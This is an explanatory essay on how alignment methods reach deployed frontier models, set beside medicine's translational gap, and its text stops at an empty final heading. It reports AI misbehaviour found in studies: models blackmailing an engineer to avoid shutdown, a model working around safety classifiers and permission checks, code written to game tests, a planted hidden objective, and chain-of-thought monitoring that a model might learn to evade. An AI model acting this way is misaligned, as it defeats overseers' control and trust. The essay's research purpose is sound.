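# Alignment research inside frontier AI labs and the gap between research and practice

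## How frontier models are trained and where alignment research enters

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend. It covers training, testing, and monitoring systems after release. Universities and non-profit institutes do a good deal of this work, but much of the most influential research comes from the companies that build the leading models. A published method affects the public only once a developer builds it into a model that people use, so it matters how often that happens and how long it takes.

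A frontier lab is a company that trains and deploys general-purpose models (models that can handle many kinds of task) at or near the highest capability of their time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are familiar examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of over 100 independent experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Industry as a whole produced more than 90% of the notable AI models of 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of its annual AI Index.

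A developer can say that a model behaves "as intended" only if someone has stated the intention. Anthropic does so at length in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the values and behaviour it wants from Claude, its family of models, and which it uses in training. Models can depart blatantly from such intentions. In 2025 Anthropic put models from several developers into fictional ethical dilemmas, and some blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, traced this behaviour in Claude 4 largely to a gap in its safety training. That training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat, while the test cast the model as an agent operating software tools. They tried fixes at several stages in the making of a model, so their work is a convenient guide to the process.

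### Pretraining

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the tokens so far. It learns to do this in pretraining, when the developer collects and filters text from the web, books and code, then adjusts the model's weights (the numerical strengths of its internal connections) to improve the predictions. *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026) puts the training data at 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more, selected from a pool 10 to 20 times larger. Pretraining takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

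Pretraining produces a base model, which only continues text. Lambert gives the example of the prompt "The president of the United States in 2006 was". A base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 answered George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona, as a page of trivia might. Tülu 3, a chat model built on the same base, gave Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped.

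Developers can work on alignment even at this stage by choosing the training text. They can filter out material that contains dangerous knowledge, and they can add new material. For example, Kutasov and colleagues had a language model write documents about the constitution and stories in which AIs behave well, then trained a base model on them in the style of pretraining. The blackmail rate in their test fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories did not target blackmail.

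### Supervised fine-tuning

All training after pretraining is called post-training. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer collects prompts with good answers and trains the model to reproduce those answers token by token. The model still learns by predicting text, but now from examples of how an assistant should respond.

At this stage, alignment researchers have to work out which answers count as good. Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI passes up a chance to misbehave, in situations very similar to those in the test. The rate of misaligned behaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the transcripts also explained the values behind its choice, the rate fell to about 3%. The most efficient training data was quite different from the test and consisted of conversations in which the user, rather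 than the AI, faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice. Training on 3 million tokens of these conversations worked as well as training on about 85 million tokens of scenarios that imitated the test.

### Preference pairs, reward models and RLHF

Many qualities of an answer are easy to judge but hard to write down as a rule. Preference training therefore uses judgments, collected as preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt, two answers to it, and a record of which answer somebody preferred.

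Lambert illustrates this with a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old. In one answer, the Apollo programme culminates in a landing in 1969, and astronauts descend in a spacecraft to collect samples. In the other, people build a special rocket, and two astronauts walk around on the moon and come home safely. Both answers are true, but a rater with a six-year-old in mind will probably pick the second, and can do so in seconds without defining what makes an explanation suitable for a child.

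Developers gather such choices in bulk. Anthropic, for example, engages workers through data platforms to make them. The developer then uses the pairs to train a second model, called the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number as a score. Training raises the scores of preferred answers and lowers those of rejected ones, using a formula that links scores to choices. If two answers' scores differ by *d*, the predicted chance that a rater prefers the higher-scoring one is 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*)), so equal scores mean even odds and a lead of 2 points means about 88%. Once trained, the reward model can score answers that no person has seen.

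In the last step, the main model writes answers to a large batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the main model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The score only approximates human judgement, and a model trained to maximise it without constraint ends up giving answers that score well but serve people badly. To limit this, the developer subtracts from the score a penalty that grows as the model drifts from its starting point.

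A reward model can also fail in situations that its training pairs never covered. Kutasov and colleagues used the reward model from Claude's RLHF to select good transcripts for fine-tuning, and got worse results than when they used another language model as the judge. They attributed this to the reward model, like Claude at the time, being poor at judging proper conduct in those scenarios.

RLHF is itself an alignment method, and its three steps (fine-tuning, training a reward model and reinforcement learning) became standard after OpenAI's InstructGPT in 2022. Much of the feedback now comes from AI models rather than humans. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on the same kind of preference pairs, but without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

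### Reinforcement learning on tasks

For some answers, a program can replace the rater. It can compare a mathematical answer with the known solution, or run code against its tests, and use the result as the reward. This method, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, has become central to post-training since DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released its R1 model in January 2025. In the 2026 Interconnects conversation *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, Lambert and Timbers, who both worked on open models at the research institute Ai2, say that human-written demonstrations have mostly gone since InstructGPT and that reward models are no longer the main target. Several developers now train separate specialist models, in areas such as mathematics and coding, and then merge their abilities into one model. This picture is based on developers who publish their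 recipes, and the closed labs may do something else.

An alignment researcher can design the tasks, or "environments", used in this training. Nearly all of Anthropic's existing environments for rewarding harmless behaviour were plain chat. Kutasov and colleagues added descriptions of software tools and varied the background instructions, but left the users' requests unchanged. Although the tools did not help with those requests, training in the altered environments substantially reduced misbehaviour in the agent tests.

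### Evaluation and monitoring

Developers alternate between training and testing, and test most heavily before release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model from September 2026, includes tests of dangerous skills and an automated behavioural audit. The audit found slightly more misaligned behaviour overall than in the company's Opus 5, but less than in the preceding Mythos 5. Anthropic's own staff ran most of the evaluations. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, is one kind of alignment research used at this stage. Interpretability analyses of Mythos 5 indicated that when the model took reckless actions for a user's sake, its internal states represented those actions as transgressive.

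Monitoring begins once the model is in use, inside or outside the company. One method uses classifiers, smaller models that screen traffic for certain content. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, released in June, describes classifiers for topics that include cybersecurity, biology and attempts to copy the model. When a classifier triggers in the company's apps, an older model takes over the request and the user gets a notice. Staff also monitor how models behave in the company's own work. They found that in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, or launched helper agents with the checks switched off.

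### What staff have and outsiders lack

Nearly every method described so far requires something that a frontier lab owns, starting with the model's weights. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes black-box access, which lets a researcher send prompts and see the replies, from grey-box access to some internal signals and white-box access to everything, including the ability to train the model further. Outside evaluators often get only black-box access, which rules out most interpretability work and any new training method that changes the weights directly. The level of access can also affect what an investigation finds. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites an exercise in which a team with a model's weights and training data uncovered an objective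 that the organisers had hidden in the model, while a team with only black-box access failed to find it.

Outsiders can download the weights of some strong models, and much academic alignment research depends on them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists this research as one of the main benefits of releasing weights. But researchers cannot tell from the weights alone how a developer made a model, and the weights of the most capable models are not public. Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose training code or dataset sizes for several of their largest systems.

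Records of use are even harder to get. According to *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025), only the companies hold logs of how users interact with the models, reports of safety incidents, fine-tuning data and algorithms, and internal test results. Without the logs, a researcher can show that a failure is possible but will struggle to say how often it happens to real users.

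Academic researchers also have little computing power. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs (the chips that do most AI training) at a time, and 85% had no budget for renting more. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) also found a median of four GPUs per accepted paper. By comparison, Ai2's Olmo 3.1, one of the few large models with a fully public reinforcement learning run, needed 224 GPUs for about 28 days. The same computation would take more than four years on four GPUs. xAI's Grok 4 has nearly 90 times as many parameters as Olmo. Staff numbers matter too. Lambert and Timbers attribute the simplicity of Ai2's recipe partly to the organisation's size, and Lambert doubts that such a recipe still represents what frontier labs do.

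Labs also restrict the outsiders they invite in. Apollo Research, an evaluation group, and the UK AI Security Institute had access to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for less than a week before its release. After autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, three external researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices working on seven questions fixed in advance. The researchers could not query the main model involved, as Goyal and colleagues recount, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

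The companies have reasons to restrict access, including trade secrets and users' privacy, and more access does not help with every problem. In simulated audits by Goyal and colleagues, extra data and computing power helped more than access to a model's internals for measuring unfair treatment of groups. For detecting lies, access to a single layer of internal states gave most of the benefit. Allen and Taufer point out that academics have often turned limited resources to their advantage by developing ideas that others later scale up. But academics mostly cannot test such ideas on a frontier model in training.

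In-house research, led by staff of a company that trains and deploys frontier models, has no such barrier. Kutasov and colleagues could fine-tune Claude Sonnet 4 and its base model, and then use the same prompts in reinforcement learning. Some argue from arrangements like this that in-house research has removed the gap between discovery and use in AI alignment, because the people who find a method work for the organisation that can put it into the next model. In medicine, years can pass before a discovery enters routine use, and many discoveries never do.

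## The gap between discovery and clinical practice in medicine

Medical researchers call the delay and loss between discovery and clinical practice the translational gap. The delay, or lag, is the time from a finding's first publication to its first documented use in patient care, although many medical studies measure until half of eligible patients get the treatment. The loss, or attrition, is the share of promising findings that never reach routine use. A vaccine that takes 20 years to reach patients has a long lag, while a promising drug that its developers abandon adds to attrition.

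### The two translational blocks

*Central challenges facing the national clinical research enterprise* (Sung, Crowley and colleagues, 2003) identified two "translational blocks" between discovery and practice. The article came out of a roundtable that the US Institute of Medicine first convened in 2000, amid worries that a generation of discoveries was helping patients too little. The first block lies between basic science and clinical studies. For example, a laboratory may find that a protein drives a disease, but nobody develops a compound that acts on the protein and tests it in people. The second lies between clinical studies and everyday care, where trials have shown that a treatment works but doctors do not prescribe it or health systems do not provide it.

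The vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), the main cause of cervical cancer, was delayed mostly at the second block. *Revisiting time to translation* (Khan, Chambers and Neta, 2021) starts the vaccine's timeline with a 2002 trial in which it reduced infections and precancerous changes. In 2006 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved a vaccine for girls and young women, and the government's advisory committee on immunisation recommended it. Uptake among American adolescents did not pass 50% until 2016, ten years later.

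Over the past three decades, a field called implementation science has developed to study this second block. *Does the "17-year gap" tell the right story about implementation science?* (Thomson, Zimmermann and Montesanti, 2025) defines it as the study of methods that help practitioners and policymakers take up research and proven practices. For example, an implementation scientist might study whether an automatic reminder gets more doctors to offer the HPV vaccine, rather than whether the vaccine works.

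### Where the figure of 17 years comes from

The best-known number in this field is 17 years, supposedly the average time for research to reach practice. In 2023 the medical journal JAMA ran a news feature titled *It Takes an Average of 17 Years for Evidence to Change Practice*. The usual source for this figure is a short review from 2000, which had 2,237 citations in the PubMed database by April 2025. Thomson and colleagues examined the 135 most recent English-language articles citing it. In 77 of them the writers quoted the 17-year gap, and in another 28 they used the review to support the general point that implementation takes too long.

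In their review, *Managing Clinical Knowledge for Health Care Improvement*, Balas and Boren (2000) examined nine procedures, including flu vaccination, mammography and beta blockers after a heart attack. For each, they divided the latest reported rate of use by the number of years between the landmark trial and that report. The average gain was 3.2 percentage points a year. At that pace, a procedure that nobody used when the trial appeared would take 50 / 3.2 = 15.6 years to reach half of eligible patients.

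They then split the 15.6 years between publication and routine care into two stages. Earlier studies suggested that evidence takes at least 6.3 years after publication to get into reviews and textbooks, which left 9.3 years for the step from textbook to routine care. A paper also spends a little over a year at a journal before it appears, so the total from submission to routine use is roughly 17 years.

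Nearly all of this total comes from the 15.6 years, a figure that depends heavily on its assumptions. It assumes that use starts at zero and grows in a straight line until it reaches 50%, a threshold that Balas and Boren themselves questioned. The average also combines treatments and tests that spread at very different rates. Cholesterol screening reached 65% about 11 years after its trial, which implies between eight and nine years to reach 50%. Clot-dissolving drugs for heart attacks had reached only 20% after about 18 years, and at that pace they would take 45 years to reach 50%.

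Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011), in *The Answer Is 17 Years, What Is the Question*, reviewed 23 papers that put numbers on delays in health research. Few were comparable, because researchers had started and stopped the clock at different events. Three of the estimates came to 17 years, but they measured different parts of the process:

- Balas and Boren measured from a paper's submission to 50% use.
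- Grant and colleagues (2003) traced the research behind five advances in the care of newborn babies back through four generations of citations. This took 13 years for artificial surfactant, which helps premature babies breathe, 21 years for intravenous feeding, and 17 for the other three.
- Wratschko (2009) gave 17 years as the upper end of a range for the time from a drug's discovery to its sale.

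The agreement may therefore be a coincidence. Morris and colleagues suggest it could also arise because citation indexes and people's memories are less complete for older work, which limits how long a lag any study can estimate. They also criticise Balas and Boren for using only the low end of an earlier estimate that evidence takes 6 to 13 years to reach expert recommendations. They calculate that using the whole range would give a total of 17 to 23 years. This correction is debatable because Balas and Boren calculated the last stage, from textbook to patient, by subtraction. If evidence takes longer to reach textbooks, that stage becomes shorter and the total stays the same.

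The 17 years also leave out the first block, because they are counted from a trial that has already succeeded. Policymakers have sometimes missed this. *Crossing the Quality Chasm* (2001), an influential Institute of Medicine report, cited Balas and Boren for a lag of about 15 to 20 years between the "discovery" of better treatments and routine care. Estimates that start from laboratory research can be much longer. Morris and colleagues list drug histories in which the time from the enabling research to the market averaged 28 years and ranged from 11 to 67.

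A longer lag lowers the return on research. An earlier analysis, which Morris and colleagues cite, estimated that the health gains from British research on heart disease between 1975 and 2005 gave a return of 9% a year on the money spent, assuming a lag of 17 years. The return would be 13% with a lag of 10 years and 6% with a lag of 25 years.

Khan and colleagues repeated the exercise for five cancer-control practices, again with 50% use as the endpoint. The practices took an average of 15 years from the landmark study to reach half of the eligible population, ranging from 13 years for doctors' advice to quit smoking to 21 for mammography. The stages varied even more. Guidelines came 3 to 17 years after the landmark study, and 50% use came up to 12 years after the guideline, or in one case four years before it. They could include only practices with good data on uptake, and all five eventually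 reached 50%. They had to leave out cancer treatments, partly because the guidelines changed too quickly to track uptake.

Alper, Dehnbostel and colleagues (2026), in *Does It Really Take 17 Years for Clinical Trial Results to Reach Clinical Practice?*, plan to trace 159 reports of trials of anaemia drugs for people with kidney disease and record how long each took to inform a published recommendation. They point out that nobody knows whether any of the old estimates still holds in the age of the internet. The study will not measure how long results take to reach patients, and they acknowledge that clinicians may ignore a guideline or change their practice without one. For now, the evidence supports only the claim that several proven preventive measures in the United States took between one and two decades to reach half of eligible people, and that some treatments were much slower.

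### How many findings get through

Studies of lag mostly follow findings that reached clinical practice. To measure how many never do, researchers have to start with a set of promising findings and track each one. *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications* (Contopoulos-Ioannidis, Ntzani and Ioannidis, 2003) tracked 101 articles published from 1979 to 1983 in six leading basic-science journals, including *Science*, *Nature* and *Cell*. Each article clearly stated that the work promised a new way to treat or prevent disease.

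By October 2002, 27 of the 101 technologies had led to at least one published randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets the treatment, and 19 of them had at least one trial with a favourable result. Five were licensed for clinical use, but only one was widely used for its licensed purpose. A technology with no published human study after 10 to 12 years was unlikely ever to get one.

Not all of the other 100 were lost treatments. In *Materializing research promises* (2004), a commentary on the results, Ioannidis suggests that many of the original claims were premature. Biologists of the time often studied one or a few pathways in diseases that turned out to involve dozens or hundreds of genes. If a promise was false, dropping it early saved money and spared patients.

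But there is evidence that the sorting is poor. *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings* (Ioannidis, 2006) describes a review of 1,026 agents tried against stroke in animals. The agents that went on to human testing had reduced the damage in animals by about as much as those that did not. If selection works like this, researchers probably drop good candidates along with bad ones.

Industry involvement in the original publication was the strongest predictor of human testing. Findings with an industry author moved to clinical experiments about eight times as fast (95% confidence interval 3 to 19). Ioannidis concluded that companies mostly develop research they have been part of from the start and seldom pick up independent academic work, even when it had won highly competitive government funding.

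This is the best medical evidence that having the discoverer and the developer in one organisation helps, but it has two weaknesses. Companies may have joined the projects that were already closest to a product, in which case some of the difference reflects the projects' promise rather than the companies' help. The eightfold difference also concerns testing in people, which is a long way from routine care. Only five products were licensed and one was widely used, too few to show whether having an industry author made any difference at the second block.

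### Who does what

Universities and public institutes do much of the basic research, often with government money. The largest government funder is the US National Institutes of Health, whose budget was $27 billion in 2003. Drug companies turn findings into products, and they have more money. Ioannidis compares that budget with the $155 billion in revenue of nine top American drug companies in 2000. Companies also pay for a large part of the research between laboratory and clinic, doing some of it themselves and hiring universities or specialised contract firms for the rest.

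Trials depend on investigators, usually doctors who enrol and follow patients. According to the Institute of Medicine's *Transforming Clinical Research in the United States* (2010), 26,000 investigators registered with the FDA in 2007, and 85% of them took part in only one trial. After the trials, regulators such as the FDA decide whether a company may sell the product. Guideline bodies, such as the US Preventive Services Task Force, weigh the published evidence and recommend what clinicians should do. Insurers and public health systems decide what to pay for. Clinicians offer the treatment to patients only after these steps, and patients may still refuse it.

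Although medicine involves many parties, a drug company can combine discovery and use, as AI developers do. It can discover a compound in its own laboratory, run the trials, apply for the licence, and then manufacture and market the drug. It does in-house research in much the same sense as a frontier lab does, and can carry a project through the whole of the first block.

The first block is still slow. In figures that Morris and colleagues collected, US drugs took about 7.5 years to go from the start of clinical testing to approval for sale, and about six of those years came before the company applied for approval. Most of the time therefore went on testing, which the company would have had to do no matter who made the discovery.

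Discovery and practice are most sharply separated after approval, when the organisations that make or test a treatment depend on many clinicians to adopt it. A company can advertise a drug and send representatives to doctors' surgeries, but it cannot prescribe it. The drug becomes routine only if a very large number of clinicians, who work for other organisations and have their own patients, habits and budgets, decide to use it. A frontier lab has far more control at this stage, because everyone who uses a model gets the methods the lab has built into it.

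### What causes the delays

Sung and colleagues attribute the first block to high costs, slow results, lack of funding, regulatory burdens, fragmented infrastructure, incompatible databases, and too few qualified investigators and willing participants. Fragmented infrastructure and incompatible databases clearly result from work being split between separate organisations, and a single organisation could in principle fix both.

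Poor communication between fields is a related problem. Ioannidis found that the *Journal of Biological Chemistry*, then the most cited journal in science, received 404,397 citations in 2005. Nine of them came from *Emerging Infectious Diseases*, a leading journal on new infections. A company that employs both biochemists and clinicians has a better chance of getting them to talk, although specialists in the same company can still ignore each other.

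Most of the other causes would remain even if research and practice were in one organisation. Trials cost money, need volunteers, and have to last long enough for patients to get better or worse. Morris and colleagues report that the median American AIDS trial from 1986 to 1996 ran for 2.6 years. Researchers then took another 1.4 years to submit the results to a journal, and publication took 0.8 years more. A single organisation would not shorten the trials by much, but it could cut the later delays, since a company can act on its own results before a journal publishes them.

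Regulation is a special case because the separation is deliberate. An outside body checks the company's evidence, and independent trials have sometimes shown that treatments already in wide use did not work. Thomson and colleagues point out that nobody has established the right pace. *So what?* (2025), a paper on the impact of implementation science, likewise accepts that speed may be unwarranted when the evidence is still developing or nobody has thoroughly tested a treatment's safety.

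At the second block, the people who produce the evidence are separate from the people who use it, so they have to reach them through journals and textbooks. Balas and Boren cite estimates that about 2 million medical articles appear each year, and that a general physician would have to examine 19 a day to keep up with the relevant journals. In one survey, 75% of physicians admitted trouble understanding the statistics that journals commonly use. Textbooks can be a poor substitute. Researchers who checked 13 surgical textbooks and review journals found that nearly half of the descriptions of how to grade the spread of stomach cancer were inaccurate.

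Doctors may also have good reason to doubt that a trial applies to their patients. Only 4% to 13% of the people who had coronary bypass surgery at the time would have qualified for the trials that established its benefits.

Better communication would solve only part of the problem, because clinicians often fail to do things they already know about. *Gaps between best evidence and practice* (Buchan, 2004) describes a study in which researchers interviewed over 6,000 adults in 12 American cities and examined their medical records. Patients had received about half of the recommended care. The omissions included aspirin after a heart attack, a cheap and well-known treatment.

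Forgetfulness and workload probably explain some of this. Balas and Boren report a pooled analysis of 33 studies and 1,547 clinicians in which prompting doctors raised delivery of preventive care by 13.1%. The gain ranged from 5.8% for cervical smears to 18.3% for flu vaccination. Reminders add no new evidence, so the doctors who responded must have lacked something other than knowledge. But most of the shortfall remained, and Buchan warns that efforts aimed only at individual professionals are unlikely to succeed.

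Some of the remaining obstacles are in the workplace. *Physiotherapists’ perceptions of challenges facing evidence-based practice*, a qualitative study of fall prevention, attributes the gap to inadequate training, treatments that fit badly with existing organisational structures, too little administrative support, and practitioners' resistance to change. These obstacles don't depend on who did the research, so a hospital that ran its own trials would still have to train its staff and reorganise their work.

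Money and access also matter. In colorectal cancer screening, the first guidelines came only three years after the landmark trial, but it took another 12 years for half of eligible adults to be up to date on screening. Khan and colleagues attribute this to insurance cover, the supply of tests and providers, and uneven knowledge of screening schedules. Non-Hispanic white Americans reached 50% in 2005, Black Americans in 2008 and Hispanic Americans in 2018. All three groups had the same evidence and guidelines, so the 13-year gap between the first and last has little to do with how research moves from laboratory to clinic.

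Doctors' advice to quit smoking comes closest to a case with no institutional hurdles. It needed no licence, no equipment and hardly any money, and doctors did not wait for official guidance. The landmark trial appeared in 1979 and the first evidence-based guideline in 1996. In 1992, the earliest year with data, 51.2% of smokers who had seen a physician in the past year reported getting the advice, so doctors may have passed the halfway mark sooner. But 13 years after the trial, almost half of those smokers did not report getting it.

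## What it would mean for the gap to collapse in AI

"The gap has collapsed" could mean that no boundary remains between the people who discover a method and the people who train the deployed model, because one company employs both. It could also mean that methods reach deployed models quickly, or that few are lost along the way. Any one of these can be true without the others.

A hypothetical lab publishes ten promising alignment methods in a year. Its training team puts two into the next model within three months and keeps using them, but never tries the other eight. The lag was short and no method had to cross a boundary between institutions, but attrition was 80%. A second hypothetical lab does no alignment research of its own but follows the university literature. It eventually makes nine of ten promising methods routine, each about three years after publication. Attrition was only 10%,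 even though the lag was long and every method came from another institution.

DPO moved quickly from research into practice. A university group released it in May 2023. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, dates the first popular model trained with it to October of that year, after a brief delay while people worked out the right data and settings. That model, Zephyr-β, was small and open, and frontier labs may well have been slower to adopt DPO.

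Lag is also hard to compare because it is measured from publication. Reeves, Chan and colleagues (2019), in *Implementation of research evidence in orthopaedics*, followed three British trials of fracture treatment. In two of them, surgeons had changed their practice before the results appeared, so the lag was negative. A company can easily produce the same result by working on a method for two years and building it into a model before publishing a paper. Measuring from the date of discovery would be fairer to universities, but outsiders seldom know that date for in-house work.

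### Levels of adoption and grades of evidence

"The lab uses this method" can describe anything from one experiment to a fixed part of every training run. Four levels cover most cases:

| Level | What the company has done | How it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Tried internally | Tested the method, perhaps on a frontier model | Not yet adoption |
| Used in one released model | Trained or run a deployed model with it | Ends the lag |
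| Standard across releases | Used it as a matter of course in successive models | Routine use; methods that never get here add to attrition |
| Later dropped | Given it up after routine use | De-adoption |

A method that a lab uses once and never again can therefore have a short lag and still add to attrition. De-adoption is different, since a lab may drop a method because it has found a better one.

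The best public evidence of adoption is a technical report or system card that names both the method and the model. One such document can show that a method was used in a single release, but only a series of them can show that it is standard. Many of these documents also focus on testing. The abstract of Anthropic's (2026) system card for Claude Opus 4.6 lists assessments of safeguards, honesty, sabotage and many other areas, and a reader may learn little from such a list about how the company trained the model.

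The next kind of evidence is a company statement. Anthropic wrote in *Teaching Claude Why* that it had significantly updated its safety training since Claude 4, using methods from that post. This is good evidence that some of the methods got past the experimental stage, but the statement covers them as a group and doesn't specify which went into which model.

Remarks by staff are weaker evidence, because an employee sees only part of a company and may be describing how things used to be. The blog post *On closed-door AI safety research* collects several. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in 2025 that most of the company's safety work goes unpublished. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said that most of its research relevant to existential risk is published. Both could be right, since French-Owen was mainly describing work on practical risks such as hate speech and self-harm.

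The weakest grade of evidence is inference, such as concluding that a lab uses a method because it hired the inventor or because its models behave as if the method had been used. Claims that a lab has dropped a method often have to rest on inference too, since companies have little reason to announce this. If a method appears in one technical report but not the next, the company may have dropped it or may have written a shorter report.

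A lab may use a method without any public record of it. Publishing takes time, and staff may think the engineering work too minor to write up. Some companies also hold papers back. The same post cites a *Financial Times* report that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. The post also suggests, more speculatively, that a lab might keep quiet about a safety method it found too expensive to use, to avoid criticism for not using it.

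These omissions bias the estimates in both directions. Undocumented use makes lag look longer and attrition look higher than they are. But if a lab tries 50 ideas, keeps five and publishes only those five, its attrition will look like zero.

### The argument in four steps

The case for a collapse runs roughly as follows:

1. The companies that deploy frontier models do much of the alignment research.
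2. A method developed in-house does not have to cross from one organisation to another before use.
3. That crossing causes most of the delay and loss between a finding and its routine use.
4. So companies soon use the in-house methods that work, and rarely lose them.

The first three claims are premises and the fourth is the conclusion. Even if the argument is sound, it covers only in-house methods. An academic method still has to be adopted by a company, so the gap could close for in-house methods and stay open for the rest.

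Counts of papers by institution, such as the one by Strauss and colleagues, bear on premise 1. The premise would be doubtful if universities and independent institutes led most of the work. It would matter less than it seems to if company papers mostly measured problems and seldom proposed fixes.

Premise 2 is nearly true by definition, but a large company can have internal boundaries. Evidence against the premise would include an in-house method that reached the company's models only after outsiders had adopted it, or one that the company lost when a rival hired the researcher who understood it.

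The obvious test of premise 3 is to compare in-house methods with academic ones. If both take about as long to reach deployed models, and about the same share never reach them, then moving methods from academia into labs can't be the main obstacle. If in-house methods do better, the result would be harder to interpret. Labs presumably choose research that suits their own models, so their methods might have done better even if they had been developed elsewhere. The same doubt applies to Ioannidis's finding that medical discoveries with an industry author reached human testing sooner.

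An in-house method that did well on a frontier model and then went unused for years would count against the conclusion. But the conclusion is impossible to refute if adoption by the lab is the only evidence that counts in identifying "methods that work". A fair test needs other evidence that a method works, such as a replication by another group or a strong result that the lab published before deciding whether to use the method.

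### A hospital that employs its own discoverers

The argument depends mostly on premise 3, which we can test by imagining a hospital with no boundary between research and practice. Suppose its own researchers show that a cheap drug, given within an hour of surgery, prevents a common complication. They can take the results to the wards before submitting them to a journal.

The surgeons may still suspect that the patients in the trial were healthier than their own. Somebody has to pay for the drug, perhaps a department that gets no credit for the complications avoided. The nurses are already busy in the hour after surgery, so they have to drop or postpone another task. The night staff need training and the prescribing software needs a new default. Sharing an employer removes the wait for a journal and the risk that nobody reads the paper, but the hospital still has to deal with these other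 obstacles.

In the qualitative study *Determinants of Adherence to Best Practice in Severe Traumatic Brain Injury*, several clinicians felt strongly that hospitals readily adopt treatments tested on their own patients, because local investigators champion them.

The evidence from real hospitals is mixed. *Do the investigative sites that take part in a positive clinical trial*, by Majumdar and colleagues, examined 25,886 heart attack patients in 659 North American hospitals. Twenty-two of the hospitals had taken part in SAVE, a trial which had shown that drugs called ACE inhibitors benefit patients after a heart attack. The SAVE hospitals sent 16% of their patients home with an ACE inhibitor, and the others sent 15%. These overall figures are a weak test of whether taking part changed prescribing, because only a third of the patients entered the study after SAVE was published. But prescribing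 rose after publication, and it rose no more in the SAVE hospitals than elsewhere.

*Effects on patients of their healthcare practitioner's or institution's participation* (Clarke and Loudon, 2011) reviewed 13 studies of this kind, including that one. Some did find a difference. Danish family doctors who had taken part in a trial of on-demand treatment for acid reflux prescribed it to 47% of their patients, compared with 27% for other doctors, although the 47% includes patients in the trial itself. In a study of 494 American hospitals, those that enrolled the most patients in trials scored 81% on following heart treatment guidelines, and those that enrolled none scored 77%. Danish practices that had joined an asthma trial followed guidelines no better afterwards, but the trial sponsor's share of their asthma prescriptions grew more than at other practices. Clarke and Loudon concluded that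 taking part in trials might lead to more use of evidence, but the size of any effect was uncertain.

These hospitals don't quite match the imaginary one, because a trial site often just enrols patients in a study that somebody else designed. *Does the site of research evidence generation impact on its translation* (Pu, Mitchell and colleagues, 2024) sets out a more direct test in Australia. Eighteen hospital wards gradually gave up alarms that warn staff when a patient at risk of falling gets out of bed. The researchers planned to give the findings to those wards and to 18 others that had not taken part, then compare how closely each group followed the findings a year later.

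Companies have similar trouble with their own discoveries. In *Exploring Internal Stickiness*, Szulanski (1996) studied 122 attempts at eight companies to copy a successful practice from one part of the company to another. He divided each transfer into four stages: deciding to copy the practice, setting it up, fixing problems after first use, and making it routine. A transfer could run into trouble at any stage, including the last, when early difficulties may give people an excuse to go back to the old way.

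Szulanski found that such failures came mainly from barriers related to knowledge, though many managers blamed poor motivation. The receiving unit lacked the background to use the practice, nobody fully understood why it worked, or the two units had a difficult relationship. All of these can arise between a research team and a training team. Szulanski expected transfers within a company to raise fewer confidentiality and legal problems than transfers between companies. But he studied only internal transfers, so his results can't show how much harder it is to move a practice between companies.

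An AI lab controls training centrally, so it avoids one of the hospital's largest problems, which is persuading each ward to adopt a change. This could make adoption fast because few people have to agree, and it would matter little where the method was discovered. An academic method would benefit just as much once those people had heard of it and believed the results. If labs adopt academic methods much more slowly than in-house ones, the boundary between the lab and academia probably matters, but if the speeds are similar, central control of training is the better explanation.

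A lab still has to make a new method fit its existing training, and inoculation prompting is a good example. Training data sometimes teach a model bad habits, such as writing code that passes the one visible test and fails on everything else. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) included an instruction in each training prompt to behave this way, then left the instruction out when they used the model. They argue that if a model already cheats when told to, training puts less pressure on it to learn cheating as a general habit. They trained a small open model entirely on cheating solutions, and with two of the four instructions they tried, it wrote better code than before training.

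A training team would still have work to do before it could use this method. The experiments covered only supervised fine-tuning, while developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning. The developer also has to know in advance which unwanted behavior to expect. In an experiment on flattery, changing "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to "Respond as if" made the instruction much less effective. In some cases, the method made models more likely to comply with harmful requests.

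Companies can also fail to follow a practice that they have already accepted. Monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, for signs of misbehaviour. Developers therefore try not to reward or punish what it contains, in case the model learns to hide its intentions. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes how Anthropic rewarded or punished this reasoning by accident several times. These failures came from the company's own procedures rather than from a boundary between organisations.

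### Hard cases

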